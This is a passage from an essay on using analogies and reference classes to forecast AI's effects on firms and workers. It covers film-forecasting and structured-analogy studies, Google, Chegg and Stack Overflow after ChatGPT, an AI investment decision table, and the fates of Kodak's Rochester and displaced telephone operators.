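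The real study used more films. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo says the researchers compared each new film with 40 others, chosen by genre, actors and story line. People saw little more than a poster and a short description, and rated how similar the films were. When the researchers added these ratings to a standard statistical model based on facts such as the budget, the average error was 25%. The published study confirms that the method beat the usual statistical models.

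Lovallo offered the method to the head of a film studio, who admitted to using one comparison for most forecasts and never more than two. The studio head turned it down, saying, "I don't want evidence out there that I should've done something different."

Films suit this method unusually well. Studios release hundreds of them, each one's success is measured by a single number, and audiences buy tickets for new films much as they did for old ones. But there aren't 40 large software companies that have already been through the arrival of AI agents. Similarity ratings are also easier to bias in a business argument, because anyone comparing a software company to Kodak already knows what happened to Kodak and may adjust the rating to get the forecast they want.

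### Asking experts for their analogies

Green and Armstrong designed a method for situations where good statistics don't exist. They suspected that people stop looking once they find an analogy that supports their forecast. When US officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, they relied on Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site and didn't look at others. Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

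In the structured version, an administrator describes the situation to several experts and gives them a list of possible outcomes. Each expert writes down as many analogies as possible, notes how each resembles the situation and differs from it, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each analogy's outcome to one on the list. The administrator then uses the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast, even if the expert expects a different one.

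Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real disputes, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay claim and a hostile takeover. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Experts were right 32% of the time using their unaided judgment and 46% of the time using structured analogies. Accuracy was 60% when the expert thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though only 23 forecasts met both conditions.

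The experts did worse when they overruled their own analogies. In 22 cases they made predictions that their analogies didn't support, and they were right 25% of the time. Following the analogies would have been right 45% of the time. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a separate study of experts' unaided forecasts, in which high-confidence forecasts were right less often (28%) than low-confidence ones (41%).

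The method has had only a small test, and Green and Armstrong didn't assign the experts to methods at random. Experts who can think of several analogies may know more about the subject. The results also varied a lot between disputes. The method hardly helped in the dispute most like a decision about AI, in which a large manufacturer was considering an expensive new technology. There, 38% of structured forecasts were right, compared with 36% for unaided judgment. In the takeover dispute, only one of 12 structured forecasts was right, which is worse than guessing.

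Lovallo and his colleagues found that using many cases worked better than using a few, but Green and Armstrong got slightly worse results, 39% or 40%, when they pooled all the analogies than when they used only the closest. With only eight disputes, that six-point gap could easily be chance. The two tasks may also differ. Pooling forty films of the same type can even out what was accidental about each, whereas an expert's third-best analogy for a pay dispute may have little to do with it. Still, in both studies it helped to think of more than one case before settling on a forecast.

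### When analogies help strategists

Executives also use analogies to find a strategy, which is a different task from estimating a firm's chance of survival. When Thomas Stemberg founded Staples, he asked whether he could create "a Toys 'R' Us for office supplies". *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2005) uses a computer simulation to study when this kind of thinking works.

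In the main version of their model, a firm entering a new industry makes nine yes-or-no choices, grouped into three broad policies. There are 512 possible strategies, and the value of one choice can depend on the others. Some firms start with a random strategy and improve it one choice at a time. Others look for a familiar industry that resembles the new one, copy the policies that worked best there, and then improve the details.

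In the model, analogies worked best for firms that knew which features made industries alike. Knowing about more industries kept improving firms' results, but knowing more about each industry soon stopped helping. If that holds outside the model, an executive who has read one good history of Kodak would do better to read about bearings or typesetting next than to read a second book on Kodak. Firms that followed a bad analogy too faithfully usually ended up behind firms that had started at random and were free to change any policy.

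Enron made this mistake with broadband, and the venture was a disaster. The company had apparently done well at trading gas and electricity, so it looked for other markets with scattered customers, unclear prices and rapid change, and broadband fit. But network capacity was poorly suited to the standard contracts that made gas trading efficient, and the telecom companies that dominated the market resented Enron's arrival.

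The simulation can't show how often real analogies are good, because Gavetti and his colleagues designed its industries so that those with similar features would reward similar strategies. Real industries may not work that way. Farjoun (2008) argues in *Strategy making, novelty and analogical reasoning* that analogy is not necessarily better than the alternatives if the situation is modeled differently.

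People may not notice which comparison has influenced them. Gavetti and his colleagues describe a 1981 experiment in which Stanford students advised on a crisis where an aggressive neighbor threatened a small democracy. Some read that refugees were fleeing in boxcars and that the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about small boats and Dean Rusk Hall, named after the US secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. The first group was more likely to recommend responding with force. Yet both groups gave the same answers when the researcher asked how similar the crisis was to the Second World War and to Vietnam.

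### Reference class tennis

People who forecast what AI will do to humanity as a whole also disagree about which past cases to compare it with. The economist Robin Hanson compares its arrival to the farming and industrial revolutions, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from the steady improvement of computer chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, calls such disputes "reference class tennis", where a reference class is the set of past cases used to make a forecast. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a debate in which each side insists on its own reference class until someone quits.

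Yudkowsky also thinks the answers are too precise. He doubts, for instance, that anyone can infer from past growth that the next kind of economy will take between a month and a year to double in size. He prefers to work out step by step what a particular kind of AI would do.

Hanson replied that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He prefers categories that a large community of researchers has already found useful, which at least makes it harder to invent a category to win an argument. Yudkowsky's alternative also has a weakness, because a detailed account of a machine that doesn't exist yet has no track record to check it against. Kahneman's team also reasoned carefully about its own project, and its estimate of how long the work would take was wrong by more than five years.

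Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, has argued against most analogies in debates about AI risk. He accepts that they can help explain an idea to a newcomer, but thinks people mistake them for arguments. Someone who compares AI to an invading alien species seems to have a theory of how AI will behave, but has only an image. An opponent can just as easily compare AI to dogs, which people bred to be useful and friendly. Barnett would rather look at how developers build and train AI systems.

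That is good advice for questions about today's systems, because researchers can test them. It is harder to follow for systems much more capable than any studied so far. A defender of analogies can say that they are a reasonable place to start, as long as someone then asks which similarities matter. The dog and alien analogies imply different answers about whether AI will absorb its makers' aims during training, and researchers can at least begin to study that.

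Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) takes nearly the opposite approach and collects as many classes as possible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can, and Freitas-Groff considers versions that surpass people. One class is species affected by the arrival of a much more intelligent one, such as the large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. Estimates of the share of these species that go extinct range from zero to 67%. Another class is known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and supernovas, for which the highest estimate over 50 years is 0.056%.

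For a third class, threatening inventions, the estimated risk depends heavily on which past inventions count as threatening. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the observed rate is zero, but few people would conclude that the risk is exactly zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical starting assumption under which, after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(*n* + 1). That risk is about 6% if we count seven past inventions as threatening, and about 0.6% if we count 80.

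The chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 comes out anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. The top of that range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, so the exercise hardly settles the matter. Freitas-Groff answers the charge of reference class tennis by arguing that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that readers can see which ones they have to rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who is very worried, for example, is probably relying on what humans did to other animals. This defense seems fair, and the same approach would improve business arguments. It would be more honest for a consultant to show a client all three classes for the software company than to show only Kodak.

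Some people reject every comparison with past cases because they think AI is different in kind. Critics object that this makes their claims untestable. If they can dismiss any reassuring precedent by saying that a future AI will be powerful enough to be an exception, no past or present evidence can change their forecast. The critics add that historians with full archives still disagree about the causes of past events, so we should be even less confident in a forecast that rests on argument alone.

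The best reply is that people can give a specific reason for thinking AI is different. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, but neither plausibly could have, so their record is weak evidence about a technology that might. People who make this claim can make it testable by predicting what should happen along the way, such as which jobs AI should be able to do by a certain date, as long as they don't keep moving the date.

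Disruption stories are poor evidence about AI if AI is very different from earlier technologies. Yet the essay that compared schools and safety nets to Kodak and Blockbuster also argued that AI will move far faster than earlier revolutions. Anyone who does treat Kodak as good evidence must count the many firms that took decades to adapt and survived, too.

### How to choose the cases

No procedure can pick the right class of past cases, but four steps make it harder to choose one just to get a particular answer. They needn't take long. McKinsey Quarterly reports that in 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, took little more than 36 hours to compile a list of 53 past counterinsurgency conflicts, with their strategies and outcomes, to compare with the war in Iraq.

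1. Name the mechanism. "AI will disrupt accounting software" is too vague to suggest any cases. If the danger is that customers will employ fewer accountants, the relevant cases are suppliers whose customers cut the staff who used their product. If the danger is cheap copies, the relevant cases are firms whose product suddenly became easy to make, as digital cameras did.

2. List the cases before looking at how they ended. Lovallo recommends that the whole team, including the most senior decision maker, agree on the cases before anyone shows the result. This is difficult with famous firms, because everyone knows their endings, so it is better to choose by a rule. The team could take every company in a trade directory from 2000 that sold business software and faced a free competitor within five years.

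3. Include the survivors, and decide beforehand what counts as surviving. A company that a competitor bought at a high price could go in either column. So could one like Garmin, which lost much of a main business and replaced it with others.

4. State what would count against the comparison. Someone who compares the software company to the typesetting firms is assuming that its customers will find it hard to leave. If an AI agent can move ten years of a customer's accounts to a competitor over a weekend, the comparison is wrong, and the company can find out by trying it on its own product.

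## What do the stories support when a firm decides its AI strategy?

One way to avoid hindsight is to test a comparison people made before they knew the outcome, such as the one between Google and Kodak. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within weeks commentators were predicting that it would do to Google what digital cameras had supposedly done to Kodak.

### Was Google the next Kodak?

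Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, made the clearest forecast. In a post on December 1, 2022, he gave Google perhaps "a year or two" before "total disruption" (Hearing, 2023, *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines*). He expected AI to eliminate the page of search results, where Google makes most of its money. Even if Google caught up on AI, he argued, it couldn't fully use the technology without destroying the most valuable part of its business.

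Others mentioned Kodak by name. Mobile Spoon's *Understanding the Innovator's Dilemma in 2023* (2022) pointed out that Google had a similar system, LaMDA, and had chosen not to release it. It put Kodak first in a list of incumbents that had made the same kind of choice. Silberzahn (2023), in *Is Google Victim of the Innovator’s Dilemma with ChatGPT?*, advised Google's leaders to study the dilemma if they didn't want to "end up like Kodak". In an interview reposted by Newsio, Cyrus Mewawalla, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, said Google had already had a "Kodak moment" in 2022, when it held back the leading product for fear of hurting its core business. His account closely matches the popular version of the Kodak story.

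Some people disagreed at the time. The Conversation said the Kodak comparison might be "overstating it", though it also warned that Google could not survive by thinking like an incumbent. Fortune (2023) reported that Gupta, an investor at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, instead expected many start-ups to struggle, because they would have to update their models every six months at rising cost while the technology giants had "almost unlimited bankrolls". Quoting only the Kodak forecasts now, or only Gupta's, would again be choosing examples by their outcome.

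Google's revenue has not fallen as Kodak's did. Alphabet (2022), Google's parent company, reported $39.5 billion from search and related advertising in the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release. By the third quarter of 2026 this had risen 60%, or about 12.5% a year, to $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The two years Buchheit gave Google ended in December 2024. Later figures in Otto's *Alphabet and Amazon earnings review and outlook* (2026) imply that Google earned about $54 billion from search in the quarter ending that month.

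Buchheit also seems to have been wrong about the mechanism, at least so far. In 2024 Google began putting AI-written answers above its ordinary search results, which should have cost it clicks on ads. But *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people clicked on 8% more of Google's ads in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that advertisers paid 4% more per click. Together these increases account for the 12% growth in search revenue that quarter, so the growth did not come from higher prices alone.

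Investors were still worried because growth in search revenue had slowed to 12%, from 16.7% in the last quarter of 2025. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% that evening, although its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years.

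Four good years don't show that Google is safe, since Kodak's market value peaked in 1996, more than 20 years after one of its engineers built a digital camera. Buchheit's forecast included a date, and the revenue figures show that it was wrong. They can't refute an undated warning that Google will "end up like Kodak", which people can repeat whatever happens. Barchart reports that another analyst, Ben Reitzes, later asked whether Google could be the next Kodak, this time because young people were searching with ChatGPT.

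Google did not win the technical race either. For more than seven months in 2026, it released no proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put it "back" among the top three laboratories on September 30. A month later, its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, with a score of 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google had opened that model only to selected users. By November 18, Google's newest model was third, behind two entrants' models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The entrants' lead was narrow, since Google led a different ranking that month (Faisal, *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown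 From OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

Google therefore kept growing while it was behind on the technology that was expected to destroy it. This was probably because of its complementary assets, which include the Chrome browser, the Android phone system and millions of advertisers. It also had far more money than most companies, and its own researchers had published the 2017 paper that systems like ChatGPT are based on. An insurance company has none of these advantages, so Google's results should give it little reassurance.

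The entrants grew as well, though they may be more fragile than the incumbents. In *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth* (2025), the strategy professor Scott Anthony argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can easily copy the business models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless that changes, he expects the two entrants to have "finite lives as standalone providers".

### The companies that AI did damage

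Chegg, which sells homework help by subscription, is a much better example of a company that AI ruined or nearly ruined. Its quarterly revenue fell 72%, from $164.7 million in the third quarter of 2022 to $46.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, while Google's search revenue rose 60%. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reports that revenue from academic services halved in the last of those four years. Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said AI had "hit our business hard".

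AI caused only part of Chegg's decline. Revenue was already falling by about 4% a year before ChatGPT, as students returned to classrooms after the pandemic. But it fell 39% in 2025, according to AlphaStreet, and nothing else in Chegg's market seems large enough to explain that. Part of the damage came through Google, another incumbent, which was keeping its users while Chegg lost them. Lutz (2025), in *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock*, writes that Chegg cut 388 jobs, 45% of its staff, and blamed both AI and a sharp drop in visitors from Google.

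Chegg announced a study assistant built with OpenAI's GPT-4 model in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It later cut costs and turned to job training, which Chegg (2026) called its "growth engine" in a $40 billion market. Training revenue rose 11% in the last quarter of 2025 but fell 6% in the third quarter of 2026. Anyone who uses Chegg's story as a lesson about adapting has to explain why adapting did so little. The simplest explanation is that Chegg sold answers that students could now get free from a chatbot, so building a better chatbot of its own would not have let it charge what it had before.

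Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, lost its users even faster. Programmers posted around 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. The decline began well before ChatGPT, so these totals don't show how much AI contributed. Unlike most disruption stories, though, this one has a good comparison group. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) estimated AI's contribution by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to those sites.

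Stack Overflow's business has done better than its public website. The company sells businesses a private version for internal use and licenses its archive to AI developers. By 2025 its annual revenue had grown to about $115 million and its losses had shrunk. It is doubtful whether this will last, because an archive of programming answers loses value if nobody adds to it. Still, anyone who says AI has harmed Stack Overflow should specify whether they mean the website or the company.

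### Losses that have happened and losses that investors expect

Many companies typically listed as AI's victims have so far lost little besides market value. In early February 2026, shares in software and information companies fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude agent do legal and other office work. Bloomberg estimated that about $285 billion of market value disappeared in one day, some of it from financial companies. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell about 16%. Yet the company's revenue had grown 7% in 2025, excluding the effects of acquisitions and currency movements.

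Share prices reflect investors' forecasts, which have been both right and wrong about AI. In May 2023 Chegg's shares lost almost half their value in a day after Rosensweig admitted that ChatGPT was slowing new subscriptions. Most of Chegg's loss in revenue came later, so the investors who sold were right. Three months earlier, Alphabet lost $100 billion in value after an advertisement showed its first chatbot, Bard, making a mistake about a telescope. Investors who sold then because they feared for Google's search business were wrong, at least about the next three and a half years.

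When software shares fall, an executive can reasonably look harder at the threat from AI. But it would be a mistake to count each fall as another failure like Blockbuster's, because that treats a prediction of failure as evidence that the prediction is true.

### Do large or new firms gain more from AI?

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In a 2025 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 55% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 17% of firms with 10 to 49. The survey covers well over 100,000 firms, but Eurostat counts a company that occasionally uses AI to translate an email the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Using AI is "not a proxy for your productivity", as Michelle Kwon, the chief operating officer of the AI video company Runway, told a conference in October 2026.

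A firm's age also matters, but in the other direction. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, and younger and more productive firms were more likely to. But more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These are the executives' own estimates, and they may have missed small gains, but they would probably have noticed if AI were about to ruin their firms or make them dominant.

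*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests why older firms may find AI harder to use. It uses Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 on tens of thousands of American manufacturers. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, by 1.33 percentage points on average. After adjusting for the kinds of firm that choose to adopt, the estimated loss was about 60 points, so large that its direction seems more reliable than its size. Older firms lost the most, and nearly a third of their loss came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking performance against targets. However, firms that had adopted earlier tended to grow more eventually.

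That pattern fits the argument in *Why New Technologies Don't Transform Incumbents* (Choudary, 2026) that older companies change one thing at a time while challengers rethink how the work gets done. But the manufacturing data predate ChatGPT and concern robots and inspection systems as much as software, so a law firm might have a very different experience.

Earlier research found an advantage for large firms. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured how many AI specialists American public companies employed between 2010 and 2018. Companies whose share of such staff rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically differ, had about 20% more sales growth, and the gains were concentrated among firms that were already large. Those companies had to hire scarce specialists and gather their own data. Today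 a ten-person firm can rent the same model as a bank, so large firms' advantage may be smaller.

These studies don't support a general rule that AI favors incumbents or entrants. They measure AI use, productivity and growth, but none estimates whether a firm that waits is more likely to fail.

### From "Kodak waited" to "spend now"

Kodak did not really wait, but even if it had, that would not show that a firm should spend heavily on AI now. The argument includes the losses from moving too late but leaves out the losses from moving too early.

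An example shows what a firm would need to know. Suppose its managers see a 30% chance that AI will seriously threaten its main business within two years. If that happens and the firm has not prepared, the firm would lose $100 million. Rebuilding the business around AI now would cost $20 million more than waiting, partly because the firm would have to redo some of the work as the tools improve.

The expected cost of waiting, meaning the average over many firms in the same position, is 30% of $100 million, or $30 million. Rebuilding now costs $20 million, so it is the better choice if it would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the firm would still have a 30% chance of losing $50 million. That raises the expected cost of rebuilding to $35 million, and the firm should wait.

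The firm could also spend $2 million on a six-month trial before deciding. In the table, the trial always reveals whether the threat is real, and the delay does no harm.

| Share of the loss that rebuilding prevents | Rebuild now | Wait | Run a trial, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $20 million | $30 million | $8 million |
| Half of it | $35 million | $30 million | $23 million |
| A tenth of it | $47 million | $30 million | $32 million |

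In the first row, the firm pays for the trial and then has a 30% chance of needing to spend the $20 million, for an expected cost of $8 million. The trial is the cheapest choice in the first two rows. In the last row, rebuilding helps so little that the firm would not do it even if it knew the threat was real, so the trial is a waste.

Disruption stories give an executive almost none of these numbers. They can't provide the 30% or the usual share of the loss that early action would prevent, because people chose the stories for how they ended. Kodak and Chegg both moved early, and their results suggest only that the share is sometimes low. The stories also omit the $20 million, since few people tell a story about a firm that bought something too soon and wrote it off. They do help with the $100 million by showing that a firm can lose everything, but most boards already know that.

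The firm can find some of the numbers itself, but it has to count the whole cost. Anthony cites an estimate by Jim Wilson of the consultancy Accenture that companies should expect to spend six dollars on people and training for every dollar on technology. Accenture sells such services, so the ratio may be too high. If the $20 million covered only software, the full cost at that ratio would be $140 million, more than the loss the spending was supposed to prevent.

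A firm can also recover from waiting. Anthony's example is DBS, a Singapore bank that was behind its local rivals in 2010 and was widely known for its digital skill by 2025. One bank proves little, but citing it is as legitimate as citing one video chain.

### Firms that saw the future and overspent on it

AT&T was the largest American long-distance telephone company in the late 1990s. Its managers saw that calls were getting cheaper and correctly predicted that households would want fast internet connections. They spent more than $100 billion on two cable companies, TCI and MediaOne, whose wires could provide those connections. But the purchases left AT&T with heavy debts while its telephone revenue was falling, and in 2001 it agreed to sell the cable business to Comcast for about $72 billion. SBC, a regional telephone company, bought what remained of AT&T in 2005 for about $16 billion and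 took the AT&T name.

Other companies spent too much on the networks between cities. Executives at WorldCom and elsewhere said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second. Much of the new cable lay unused for years, and several of its owners went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002, after it admitted to accounting fraud. The internet did transform business, as the investors had expected, and companies that had not paid for the cables, such as Netflix, later used them to deliver video.

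AT&T was also chosen as an example because it failed, so its story can't show that eager firms usually fail. The story is useful mainly as a reminder that a firm can be right about a technology but wrong about how much to pay, when to pay it, and who will profit.

The sums in AI are now larger than AT&T's. Rijo reports that Alphabet has listed $1.08 trillion in commitments that run past 2031. The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) reports that Alphabet burned $5.9 billion in cash in one quarter and that its finance chief expects capital spending to "increase significantly" again in 2027.

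Unlike the empty cables, what Alphabet has built has paying customers. Its cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and cloud operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. This is good evidence that the spending so far was not a bubble, but weaker evidence about commitments that run into the 2030s. Some of the customers are AI companies spending their investors' money, including Anthropic, in which Google holds a stake. Their demand could fall quickly if the investors lost patience.

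Most firms will never build a data center, but they can still overspend on AI pilots. In *Top futurist Amy Webb sees Fortune 500 firms suffering from 'learned helplessness'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the consultant Amy Webb complains that large companies are late to AI and are also putting "enormous amounts of capital" into pilots "with no strategy ahead of them". She blames "fear and FOMO" (the fear of missing out). Webb sells advice, and she offers anecdotes rather than figures. Still, if she is right, a firm can be late to AI and also spend too much on it, and a story about Kodak would make the overspending worse.

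### The case for hurrying

People who want firms to move faster can fairly reply that AI leaves less time than earlier technologies did. Kodak released its first consumer digital camera under its own name 20 years after one of its engineers built a prototype. Chegg's quarterly revenue fell by nearly three-quarters in four years. Its customers already had a phone and a browser, so competitors could reach them without factories, shops or a sales force.

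The technology is also improving quickly. Until the end of September 2026, Google's best model outside the Flash class scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index. Seven weeks later, its newest one scored 61. Part of that jump reflects Google's long gap between releases, but costs were also falling fast. Gemini 4 Neon, on its "high" setting, matched the score of the model Google had introduced three weeks earlier and cost less than half as much per task. If an executive tests AI on a job in spring and finds it too unreliable or expensive, that conclusion may be wrong by autumn.

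A slow organization therefore can't always wait for proof. If retraining staff and rebuilding systems takes three years, and a serious threat could arrive in two, a firm that starts when the threat is obvious will finish too late. The table assumed that a six-month trial did no harm, but if half the firm's customers would leave for good during the trial, it looks much less attractive. This is a better argument for speed than any of the disruption stories, because it depends on the firm's own lead times and customers, which its managers can investigate.

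But rapid improvement also makes it more expensive to commit early. A firm that signed a long contract for an AI model in October 2026 could have been paying twice the going rate by late November. A system designed around one model's weaknesses may be pointless once the next model lacks them. Fast change is thus a reason to act soon on things that will keep their value, such as putting the firm's records in order and learning which tasks AI does well, and to avoid large purchases that are hard to reverse. Webb similarly recommends "being flexible" over trying to become "AI native", though flexibility has drawbacks too, as Nokia found.

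How much a firm should hurry depends most on what it sells. Managers can have someone try every few months to get the firm's product, or an acceptable substitute, from a cheap chatbot. Chegg would have failed this test early in 2023. A firm that fails has little time, but it also has less reason than others to spend money adding AI to its old product, since customers can already get the same thing elsewhere. It may do better to look for something else those customers will pay for, or to run the old business for cash while it lasts.

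## Can people and societies be compared with failing firms?

Jeffrey Katzenberg's warning to creative workers and the essay that compared schools and safety nets to Kodak both take the claim that firms that did not adapt died and apply it to people and institutions that aren't firms. The claim is unreliable even for firms, and if it were true of every firm in history, it still wouldn't follow that people who do not adapt to AI will be left behind.

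In 2014, Lepore granted that schools, churches and many hospitals have revenues and expenses, but argued in a passage Crooked Timber quotes that their "values and goals are remote from the values and goals of business". Slate wrote that she turned to this argument "a little awkwardly" after attacking the evidence for disruption theory. One commenter at Crooked Timber replied that churches have always disrupted each other, and that many religious movements began as outsiders whom the establishment dismissed as cranks.

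A university with admirable values can still lose its students to an AI tutor, so Lepore's objection doesn't refute a prediction that it will. But the objection does count against assuming that the loss would be an improvement. When customers leave a video chain for something they like better, that is usually good enough evidence that they are better off. Students leaving a university is weaker evidence of an improvement, because part of a university's purpose is to serve people who never pay it fees, by doing research and training doctors.

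### What a firm can do that a person can't

When a firm closes, its workers can look for other jobs and its creditors can sell its buildings and machines to someone with a better use for them. The economy may even gain. A person can't be closed down, and a translator who is 45 when her skill loses most of its value still has to pay rent for the next 40 years.

Shareholders and workers also face different risks. An investor who splits $100,000 equally among 100 companies loses $1,000 if one of them fails, and may be glad that all 100 took chances. Most workers have one occupation at a time, so they can't spread their risk this way. Advice to bet everything on a new technology can therefore be reasonable for a firm's shareholders but reckless for its employees.

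Firms have narrower aims than people or societies. A company that drops its least profitable customers may have adapted well, but a public hospital that turns away its sickest patients has failed. People also want things from work besides income, such as companionship and a sense of being good at something. Someone who decides not to retrain at 60 may be making a sensible choice about how to spend the next five years.

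Finally, a society has duties to people who lose. Bankruptcy frees a firm from some of its obligations, and others must meet them or bear the loss. After Kodak's bankruptcy, a settlement with the US government required Kodak to pay the first $49 million for cleaning up its polluted site and the river beside it. New York State agreed to pay up to the next $49 million, and Kodak and the state would split any further cost.

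The comparison has some use because workers, like firms, have complementary assets. A nurse's license or an accountant's long relationship with clients may protect them for a while even if AI does much of the technical work, as popular typefaces protected the typesetting firms. This is a reason to ask what a particular worker has that employers will still need, not to tell everyone to adapt.

### Rochester after Kodak

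Accounts of Kodak usually end with the bankruptcy and leave out the people who worked there. *Closure of the Kodak plant in Rochester, United States* (Atteridge and Strambo, 2021) reviews what happened to the company's home city. It repeats the popular account of why Kodak failed, but its evidence about Rochester doesn't depend on that account. Kodak employed about 62,000 people there in 1982 and accounted for half of the area's economic activity. When it emerged from bankruptcy in 2013, it employed 2,300.

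The Rochester area did not collapse. Total employment there rose from 414,400 in 1980 to 503,200 in 2010, according to an article quoted by Planetizen, a website about city planning. Some of the new jobs came from firms that former Kodak employees started. Others were on Kodak's old industrial site, where about 45 other companies employed at least 4,500 people by 2013. The head of a local business group called Kodak's bankruptcy a "non-event" for most residents.

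Employment in the Rochester area grew by 21% over those 30 years, which is better than the disruption story would suggest but well below the national figure of about 40%. Wages in Rochester were above the national average in the 1980s and below it by 2010. Atteridge and Strambo found that the new opportunities went mainly to skilled workers. Many less skilled workers from the factory floor lived in the city center, which decayed, and by 2016 almost a third of the city's residents lived in poverty.

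Nobody seems to have published a study that follows the earnings of Kodak's own workers. The area's totals can't replace one, because the people who got the new jobs may not be the people who lost the old ones.

### The telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed individuals. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next 20 years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. It did this one city at a time, so the researchers could compare cities that had the new switches with similar cities that did not. They used family trees from a genealogy website to trace women from one census to the next, including women who had married and changed their names.

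Operators whose city switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later than those whose city hadn't. The figure is fairly low because many young women left the job within a decade anyway. Operators over 25 lost the most, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among women still working, those from cities that switched were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation.

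The next generation did much better. After a city switched, its number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%, which eliminated nearly 2% of young women's jobs. Yet the share of young women with jobs hardly changed. More of them became secretaries and typists, or took lower-paid work in restaurants. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

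The second result is less certain than the first. The estimated effect on young women's employment is close to zero, but its 95% margin of error is wide enough to include a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared. The recovery also seems to have been weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

Nothing in the study suggests that the older operators suffered because they refused to adapt. A 1933 government report described 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later 51 of them had work, 18 with the telephone company and 33 elsewhere, though many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before. The younger women fared better because they had not yet begun the career that disappeared, not because they were better at adapting.

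A firm's fate is a poor guide to what happens to its workers. AT&T adopted the new technology and prospered, but its operators lost their jobs as a result. Many of Kodak's skilled workers did well after the company failed.

### How much does losing a job cost?

Economists study mass layoffs because a worker who loses a job along with hundreds of others probably didn't lose it because of poor work. The best-known study is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They used administrative records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s to follow people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years. Those who left a sharply shrinking firm lost about 25% of their annual earnings over the long term, compared with similar workers who kept their jobs.

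Later research found a similar pattern elsewhere. Earnings drop and then partly recover as people find work, but hourly pay falls at the time of the layoff and hardly recovers. *Laid-Off Workers in a Time of Structural Change* (1996) examined displaced workers in Massachusetts who had asked for government help finding a job. Those from declining industries took especially sharp pay cuts, which suggests that workers lose most when demand for their skills is shrinking everywhere.

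Losing a job can do harm beyond lost income, and a theory about how firms fail doesn't cover that harm. A 2009 study by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched Pennsylvania earnings records to death records. It found that death rates among long-serving men were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. The increase shrank quickly, but was still 10% to 15% twenty years later. Men who were already becoming ill may have been more likely to lose their jobs, which could explain part of the early increase, though probably less of it in mass layoffs.

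### Is AI already displacing workers?

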